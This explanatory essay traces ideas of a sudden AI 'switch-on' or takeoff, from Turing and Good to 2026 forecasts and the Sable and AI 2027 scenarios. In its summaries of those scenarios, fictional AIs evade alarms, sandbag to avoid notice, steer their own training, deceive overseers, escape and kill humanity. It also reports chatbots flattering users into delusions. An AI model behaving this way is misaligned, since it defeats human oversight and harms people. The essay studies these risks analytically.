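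Newspaper coverage of Blake Lemoine's claims suggested a different kind of switch-on moment, in which an AI becomes sentient. Lemoine, a Google engineer, began talking to the company's language model LaMDA in 2021 to check it for hate speech, and came to believe it was sentient. *The Washington Post* reported this in June 2022 under a headline about an engineer who thought Google's AI had "come to life". Lemoine also published a transcript, assembled from several conversations, in which he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and LaMDA agrees. He asks whether it got its soul all at once or gradually, and it answers that the change was gradual.

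These answers are poor evidence of what LaMDA was like inside, since a model trained on human writing can continue a conversation about souls by either claiming or denying that it has one. Google said the evidence didn't support Lemoine's claim, and fired him. Still, the transcript describes a slow change rather than the event that "come to life" suggests.

Since 2025, some users have reported waking up a chatbot. In May of that year, *Rolling Stone* interviewed a woman whose husband, a mechanic in Idaho, had started using ChatGPT for help at work. The chatbot told him that his questions had ignited a spark, that it could now feel, and that he was the "spark bearer". This gave him the same role as the person who switches on the machine in a film.

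As far as anyone knows, the model's weights were the same before and after, so the awakening existed only in the text the user and the chatbot produced together. Chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to, and OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Each reply also becomes part of the input for the next. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, use the term "delusional spiral" for the result, in which delusions grow stronger through talking to an AI companion. The user may remember one moment, but friends and developers have many conversations in which to notice that something is wrong. Individual reports like these can't show how common the problem is.

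### What people believe about AI

Surveys give a better picture of the public than anecdotes do, though few of their questions concern suddenness. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI read eight statements about its future, four hopeful and four fearful. The one labeled "Uprising" read, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." The idea was familiar to 44 percent, while 30 percent thought it likely to come true and 16 percent thought it unlikely. It concerned 45 percent and excited only 7 percent. Slightly more people, 51 percent, were concerned that AI would make humans unnecessary in jobs and relationships.

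The "Uprising" statement doesn't mention an uprising, so a person could agree with it while expecting computers to gain power gradually over fifty years. Four of the other statements described a threshold, such as AI allowing people to live forever, and Cave and colleagues found these less familiar and less believable than the statements about gradual change. This is slight evidence against the idea that the public thinks mainly in sudden leaps. The comparison is rough, however, because the threshold statements were also more extreme.

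The survey offers little direct evidence about films. When the researchers asked people to describe AI in their own words, a quarter of the answers mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Two of them named *The Terminator* and six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains the term they were asked to describe. The researchers didn't ask about films, so more people may have had one in mind. The answers do include one part of the switch-on account, the belief that it is already too late. About 62 percent felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some of them explained that the technology would advance whatever anyone did.

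Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, to study how people make sense of AI. They also used software to find the main topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified three central debates: whether developers program AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from large amounts of computing power, whether an AI is a tool or a kind of mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. None of the three is about a switch-on moment, though someone who believes that abilities emerge may have more reason to expect a sudden change. The researchers set out to develop a theory and did not test where such beliefs come from.

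Some political writing about AI describes a different decisive moment, in which people must act now or lose their chance. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos and argue that all three rely on a "critical juncture logic", in which the future depends on one radical intervention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments act, and calls for an "off switch", meaning the ability to halt AI development worldwide. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to free technology from regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute opposes harms to marginalized people today.

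One text per group is a narrow basis, and the comparison seems forced for the third manifesto, which calls for a long effort by many communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

Some academic papers also describe a moment when AI becomes self-aware, as Skynet does at 2:14 a.m. in *Terminator 2*. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion connected the loss of control with mental states such as consciousness or sentience. One paper divides the short term from the long term at "the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness". The review covers only journals in two databases, though, and a lot of AI safety research appears elsewhere.

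### Does science fiction distort AI policy?

Some opponents of strict AI regulation think fiction influences AI policy. In legal scholarship, their argument begins with decades of films and television series in which machines rebel and kill people. Social science research suggests that such stories give audiences a negative view of AI. Frightened voters and politicians may then support pauses, moratoria or licenses. A pause could be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and licenses could slow innovation. These opponents conclude that policymakers should correct for the influence of fiction before they decide anything.

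The first step, from films to attitudes, is plausible but hard to prove. People who watch many films about killer robots may favor regulation, but perhaps they choose those films because they already worry about technology. An expert's warning can also affect both the film and the law, as Ware's did. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to watch different films and ask them about specific policies some weeks later.

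Experiments on wording suggest that the effect would be real but limited. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 study in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher policing, but most of the virus group did too.

The argument that these attitudes shaped laws is even weaker. Biden's order dealt with deepfakes and safety tests, and NSDD-145 dealt with spies and hackers. If fear of a machine uprising had driven these policies, we would expect them to show some trace of it. The preference for existing arrangements also works in both directions, since a country without AI rules may find it just as hard to introduce them.

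Even if a film caused a fear, the danger could still be real, and we would need evidence from outside the film to find out. Fiction can also lead people to take a risk too lightly. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that the advisers on two 1998 asteroid films wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the threat seriously. Reagan met the same reaction in June 1983, when some of the lawmakers at the table tried not to smile as he described the plot of *WarGames*.

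## The intelligence explosion argument from 1965 to 2026

Outside fiction, the main argument for an abrupt change is the intelligence explosion. Designing machines takes intelligence. If a machine became better at it than people are, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the improvements might come faster and faster. This doesn't require a machine to become conscious or anyone to throw a switch. The argument does include a threshold, though, and much of the dispute since 1965 is over how quickly change would come once machines crossed it.

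### Minds and atomic piles

Alan Turing (1950) illustrated such a threshold with an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away. If the pile is above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds resembled the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one new idea. He called a few minds "supercritical" because one idea can lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

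If each idea leads to 0.9 further ideas on average, one idea leads to a total of about ten, including itself. At 0.99 the total is about a hundred, and at 1 or more the chain may never end. Near 1, a small change in the average therefore has a large effect on the total. But people can approach a threshold like this slowly. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, stacked it layer by layer and counted neutrons as they went, so they knew roughly when the chain reaction would sustain itself.

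Turing offered the comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not as proof. It also concerns how a mind responds to ideas, not machines that build other machines. The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to that in an early remark, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), that the making of automata "can become explosive" if each one produces others more complex than itself.

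### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, gave the argument its standard form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines, which contain five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
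3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so by definition it could design better machines. He then claimed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But an explosion requires each improvement to bring the next at least as quickly, and Good gave no reason to expect this. He did consider how people would build the first ultraintelligent machine. If they could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, he thought it "fairly probable"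 that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

Good also answered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He found it curious that people seldom discussed the last invention outside science fiction, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

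Good expected his machine to be a very large artificial neural network that people would teach much as they teach a child, partly through positive and negative reinforcement, rather than one that would start with a switch. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and valued the machine at a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the delay is not evidence about what would happen once such a machine existed.

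In 1967, two years after his paper, Good went briefly to Hollywood to advise Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009). The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, supposes that his papers on machine intelligence made him the obvious person to ask. Clarke's novel gives Good a part in HAL's history. In a passage quoted in the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky have shown how to generate neural networks automatically, so that engineers can grow artificial brains much as human brains develop. But HAL never designs a better computer, so the film has no intelligence explosion of the kind Good described.

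### Vinge and machines that "wake up"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, brought back the language of waking. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed several ways this could happen. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users, rather like the telephone exchanges in Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein". People might also connect themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

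Vinge imagined the researchers' surprise: "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". They have adjusted a model they already had rather than switched one on, which is closer to a training run than to Frankenstein's laboratory. He argued that intelligence greater than ours would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence in still less time, and that reasoning doesn't depend on a machine waking up.

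He expected signs beforehand, such as machines taking over more and more skilled jobs, but he saw little chance of stopping the development of superintelligent machines, because if one country banned them, another would build them first. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, one of their days would give it about 2,700 years to plan an escape.

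The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vernor Vinge* (2024) calls him a "prophet of the Singularity", and its list of his fiction includes *True Names* (1981) and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The second of these begins with researchers who accidentally revive an ancient, malevolent superintelligence. Vinge had thus published an activation scene a year before his essay. When he quoted Good's argument in the essay, he left out the remark about taking science fiction seriously. He was less certain of the singularity than his reputation suggests. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his work, includes a 2007 talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

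Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity, after which the old ways of understanding events no longer work. Nearly all reject the robot uprising seen in films. But the discontinuity lasts a few hours in some accounts and decades in others, and the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts superintelligence and acceleration without any special break. The speed of the change is therefore a separate question from whether it would happen.

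### Effort divided by difficulty

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of the change as a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, gives it as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff. Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days.

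Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the ratio shows that it depends on how effort and difficulty change as the system improves. If a fixed team works on a system that stays equally hard to improve, the system's intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the system does the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and its growth is geometric, like Skynet's in *Terminator 2*. The doubling time gets shorter only if the system also gets easier to improve, or if effort grows faster than intelligence. If the system gets harder to improve in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence again rises by the same amount every year, even though it does all the work itself.

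Bostrom thought the effort going into improving AI would increase enormously, first because a promising project would attract interest and then because the AI would take over its own improvement. A comment in *Superintelligence 6* calls his case for a faster takeoff weak. An AI might get a sudden, one-time boost from spare computing power or from text it had not yet read, but the commenter thought developers had probably used up both already. The commenter was wrong about text. Language models later gained a great deal from reading much of the internet, though developers took years to exploit it.

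### One project or the whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one project could find the insights that let its AI improve itself and then overtake the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson, an economist, replied that progress comes from many small innovations, which firms buy, sell and copy, so no single project would get far ahead. He accepted that the economy as a whole might one day grow much faster, so the two disagreed about where the growth would happen as well as about its speed. Oversight inside one laboratory could decide the outcome if Yudkowsky is right, but would miss most of what was going on if Hanson is.

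In 2018 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, proposed a test for distinguishing a slow takeoff from a fast one. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output has recently grown about 3 percent a year, a rate at which it takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require about 19 percent a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because someone should have AI that can raise output by half before anyone has AI that can double it in a year. He thought the two would probably arrive years apart, although he later gave a fast takeoff a chance of about 30 percent.

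"Slow" is misleading here. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses the example of an AI that can replace people at any work and whose output triples every year. In the year when AI first produces as much as all humans together, total output is about twice what it was four years earlier, when AI's share was around 1 percent. The next year, AI's output triples again and total output doubles. If human output also grows a little, this passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Yet in five years AI has gone from about a hundredth of human output to three times human output.

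Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, studied past economic growth for the research group AI Impacts. He looked for cases in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One candidate was the 300 years after 1300, because output had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. He rejected it because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was a recovery. Economic output could also be a late warning of danger, because people might lose control of an AI before it had much effect on the economy.

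### A worked example

Whether the feedback speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder AI research gets as it goes on. Let r be the number of times AI research ability doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. To double ability once more, researchers have to multiply that total by 2^(1/r). But if AI does all the research, it works twice as fast after each doubling of ability, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

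If the first doubling takes 12 months, the first five look like this:

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Length of the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | about 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | about 110 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | no end |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | no end |

The value r = 1 corresponds to Turing's critical size. Below it, AI keeps improving itself but ever more slowly, while above it, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time in theory. With r = 2, the first five doublings make AI 32 times as capable in just under 34 months, and all the rest would fit into the next seven months. In reality the doublings would have to stop at some point, because chips, electricity and the remaining room for improvement are limited. The formula also ignores experiments, which don't run faster just because the researcher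 thinks faster.

Even in the explosive case there is time to intervene, but less with each doubling. Suppose an outside review of a new model takes three months. With r = 2, reviewers could finish four consecutive reviews during the first doubling, but only one during the fifth. The ninth doubling would last about three weeks, so the developer would have replaced the model several times before the reviewers reported. A government that wants the power to stop the process would have to establish that power during the early doublings, when progress still looks ordinary.

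### What the evidence supports

Estimates of r are too uncertain to show which row of the table applies. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for research on AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at the top only about 60 percent as long. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power at four AI companies. One version of their model suggested that they could, but another suggested that companies need both, in which case a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

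History gives some support to both sides. AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps in past technologies and found ten clear cases, including the first nuclear weapons, in which more than a century of progress at the earlier rate happened all at once. Such jumps are rare, but they do happen, so nobody can rule one out for AI on the grounds that technology always advances smoothly. The study provides much less evidence about feedback, because nuclear weapons don't design their successors.

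A takeoff could also be quick without any jump. In a 2023 report, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Its best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. Its model gave a median estimate of three years, with about half a year under aggressive assumptions and about 16 years under conservative ones. Progress in the model is driven by rising investment and the growing use of AI in research, without any discontinuity.

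The most recent measurements, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

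If AI did all the research, r = 1 would produce a constant doubling time. But r could be lower, with companies making up the difference by adding people, chips and money. Time horizons alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because estimating r requires a record of the effort as well as the results.

METR's second finding, about pretraining loss, is better evidence of acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also from November 2026, METR used data OpenAI had just published about its own models to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown. If AI is speeding up AI research, we should expect a curve like this. However,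 the data come from a single company, and a few unusually good ideas from human researchers could also produce such a curve. That explanation will be less convincing if the rate rises again in 2027 and 2028.

Better measurements may not end the dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them AI experts. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed over forecasts and causes, but rarely over current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the present state of the technology but not about how fast new abilities would arrive or whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, but Hanson and Yudkowsky differed in much the same way in 2008.

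### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

A paper from November 2026 separates some of these causes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, considers a catastrophe that unfolds within minutes to a couple of weeks, and splits the path to it into six conditions:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe.
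3. If it doesn't, it can quickly learn what is missing.
4. It quickly turns this knowledge into control over something dangerous.
5. Knowledge and control together are enough to make it capable of catastrophic harm.
6. It quickly uses that capability to do harm.

Luuk's list assumes the superintelligence that Good's argument ends with and deals with what might happen next. Someone could therefore accept an intelligence explosion and still doubt that a sudden catastrophe would follow. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, is most doubtful that an AI could quickly learn new things about the physical world. Experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and did not detect it until 2012.

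Luuk simulated agents that choose which hypotheses to test. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of picking at random. This is 0.1 for a regular agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular one, depending on the task. The speed of the tests had a larger effect than intelligence. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical setting, where each test took 100 times as long.

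These results don't refute the intelligence explosion argument. Luuk gave both agents the same list of hypotheses, and 0.9 is nine times 0.1, so the superintelligent agent could be at most nine times as fast. It can't think of a new hypothesis, invent a quicker test or make itself smarter, which are the abilities Good and Yudkowsky had in mind.

Luuk's result on approvals depends less on these assumptions. When ten important steps in the digital setting required a slow authorization, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A compulsory wait slows a fast agent proportionally more, because the agent spends so little time on everything else. Approvals have this effect only if the agent can't get around them, and Luuk admits that some digital systems have no physical barrier to prevent that.

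Luuk also accepts that an AI could learn quickly where it can run its tests on a computer. Much AI research can be done this way, so slow experiments may limit the feedback Good described less than they limit drug research. But some AI experiments are long training runs on huge numbers of chips. Until researchers find a way to do without such runs, the people who control the chips can refuse to start the next one.

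## Risk scenarios of 2025 with and without a decisive moment

In 2025 a book and an online scenario turned the idea of an intelligence explosion into stories with companies, dates and people making decisions. Both describe human extinction, although the scenario also has a second, more hopeful ending. By then, other researchers were describing catastrophes that build up over decades, without an intelligence explosion or a single powerful AI. The accounts disagree about when the last chance to prevent the disaster comes and who has it.

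### Sable and the first real try

The middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, tell the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic has just trained. Sable remembers what it learns, reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on a set of math problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes the book's calculation that Sable thinks more than a trillion of its number lists in that time. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

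Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen methods that worked on earlier models. But during the sixteen hours, Sable's reasoning drifts into what amounts to a new language, and an alarm that should go off doesn't. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day on its answers. While solving some of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its later versions to have, so that the training will strengthen them. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that was still open when the book came out, but it holds back to avoid attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace the weights of a smaller model. Sable builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine, a pandemic comes in several waves, and in the end everyone dies.

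The story doesn't depend on Sable becoming conscious, and nobody switches it on at the critical moment, since it has been running throughout its training. Galvanic's engineers seem to have the last chance to stop Sable, because they could end the sixteen-hour run or delete the model, but they don't know that they need to. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the last reliable chance earlier, before anyone trains a system this strong, and they want governments to be the ones who act then.

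Their reason is an argument about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates it (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It has four steps:

1. Nobody can safely test an alignment method on an AI that is able to kill everyone, because if the test fails, nobody is left to learn from it.
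2. Developers therefore have to test their methods on weaker AIs.
3. A weak AI that reasons correctly will see that it can't take over, so its good behavior is poor evidence of what a stronger one would do. In the same way, you can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten.
4. The methods must then work the first time developers use them on an AI that is strong enough, under conditions in which nobody has tried them.

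Yudkowsky compares this with engineering projects that allowed no second attempt. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth after it reached Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its aging battery but accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never heard from the lander again, because the error had cut off the link they needed to correct it. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to hold off a German invasion until its army could respond. French commanders expected the Germans to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans were quicker, and the French understood their error too late to prevent defeat.

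The French example also shows that a disaster can be gradual and still be final, since the German army crossed the border one battalion after another. Yudkowsky complains that critics keep treating the first-try argument as a claim that an AI would win at once. The argument does require a threshold beyond which people can't recover from a failure. That threshold depends on the world's defenses as well as on the AI. A company could cross it without anyone noticing, by training a better model, giving an old one more chips, or connecting it to more of the outside world.

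Several researchers think the argument undervalues practice on weaker systems. In quotations collected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, points out that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Defenders of the essay reply that nobody denies this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. One commenter calls this a quantitative disagreement about how well lessons from weak AIs carry over to strong ones, which the essay cannot settle. That seems right. The historical examples show that such lessons can fail, but not how often. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years, and as another commenter observes, the German plan of 1940 also had only one try.

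The speed of progress also matters, because AIs about as able as human researchers could do much of the safety work if they existed for some years before much stronger ones. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that presents the case for expecting human extinction, thinks a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that someone can accept the whole first-try argument and still think the length of the window matters a lot.

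Yudkowsky and Soares consider Sable's rise an especially slow scenario. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. This would have removed the middle of the story, but readers would have found it less plausible. They compare such a leap to August 6, 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb. The bomb was a leap only for people who read about it in the newspapers, since the scientists at Los Alamos had been working on it for more than two years and had tested one three weeks earlier. Similarly, an AI improvement that seems sudden to the public could look gradual to the company's staff.

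The supplement's *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* also explains why the story gives Galvanic AI supervisors and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. If the company had been careless, readers might have thought Sable won only because the authors were cynical about the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most reckless real company to be less careful than Galvanic, and they argue that its behavior matters most because three careful companies can't prevent a disaster that a fourth one causes.

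### A committee decides about Agent-4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an online scenario, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of models that each help to build the next. It has no single leap like Sable's night of thinking. Agent-1 mainly speeds up the company's programming. Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-3 programs better than the best humans, and by September 2027 Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research. OpenBrain uses its best models internally well before the public can use anything comparable, so most of the important events happen out of public view.

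Agent-4 has goals of its own. OpenBrain's safety researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence of this, and in October 2027 someone leaks their memo to the press. A small committee of company leaders and government officials then has to choose between continuing to use Agent-4, with quick repairs, and restricting it while researchers investigate. China is close behind, which makes any delay look dangerous.

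In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's purposes. People come to trust Agent-5 with the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 the AIs kill them. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, obtains proof that it has been deceiving them, and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

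In the race ending, the last chance to prevent the killing comes more than two years before it happens. A small committee makes the decision, knowing that it is important and having some evidence to go on. This is an oversight point in the full sense, because the committee can actually stop the work, but it would be hard to make exciting in a film. For months after the committee makes the wrong decision, life gets better for most people.

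The fork in AI 2027 comes partly from how the scenario was written. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, the race. They then added a branch because they also wanted to show how things could go better. They could probably have placed the fork earlier, for instance at the theft of Agent-2 or at the decision to let AI do most of the research. October 2027 is where they chose to start the second version of the story, though readers may remember it as the moment that decided everything.

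Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, describes a related difficulty in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, but detailed statements are less likely to come true than vague ones. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance. A detailed scenario can still be worth writing, since its authors have to specify who would be present when decisions are made.

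### How the dates have moved

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027, the year in the scenario's title, had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the passage from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent.

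Their forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added new methods so that they would depend less on METR's time horizons.

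The largest change came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. At roughly that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

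Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modeling may contain errors. METR would not be surprised if the true speed were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and a value near 1.3 would presumably eliminate the five-month lead. Still, although the case for having an oversight committee doesn't depend on which year is forecast, a government using these forecasts in February to decide when to have one ready would have planned for a considerably later date than a government using them in November.

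### Hollywood plots and steep slopes

The journalist Timothy Lee objects that stories of this kind depend on one event that changes everything, like the spider bite that creates Spider-Man. Lee's 2024 essay in Understanding AI, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, predates the two 2025 scenarios and mainly criticizes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Lee argues that AI already helps to improve AI, without any dramatic effect. Meta's report on its Llama 3.1 models describes more than 30 uses of earlier models to filter or write training data. Yet Meta credited 736 people with work on Llama 3.1, up from about 170 for Llama 2. Lee expects AI to take over the work gradually, with no sudden jump when it takes over the last part, because it will already be doing most of the work by then.

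Automating the last part of a job can matter more than this suggests. Suppose AI does its share of a research project in almost no time, while people do theirs at normal speed. If AI's share is 90 percent, the project goes ten times as fast as before, and at 99 percent it goes a hundred times as fast. Once people do none of the work, their speed no longer limits the project, though the supply of chips still does. A reader of Understanding AI similarly commented that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only after companies have automated the last few human bottlenecks. The last few percent could bring most of the acceleration, though Lee may be right that no particular day will stand out.

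Lee also doubts that there will be just one superintelligent AI. A person with a good chess program can compete with another chess program. Similarly, if everyone has a powerful AI assistant, people can ask theirs for help against an AI that tries to take over. This works only if the assistants are loyal to the people who ask. In *AI 2027*, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 work together because they have the same goals.

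*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a more thorough case against abrupt change. It argues that a technology's effects depend on how fast people adopt it, and that people adopt it slowly when mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, for purposes such as criminal sentencing and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

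In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. More importantly, the events of *AI 2027* require only AI companies, governments and the military to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models. This answer is strong for AI research but weaker for the later part of the story, in which AIs need factories and robots. AI Futures Project concedes that there are more obstacles there.

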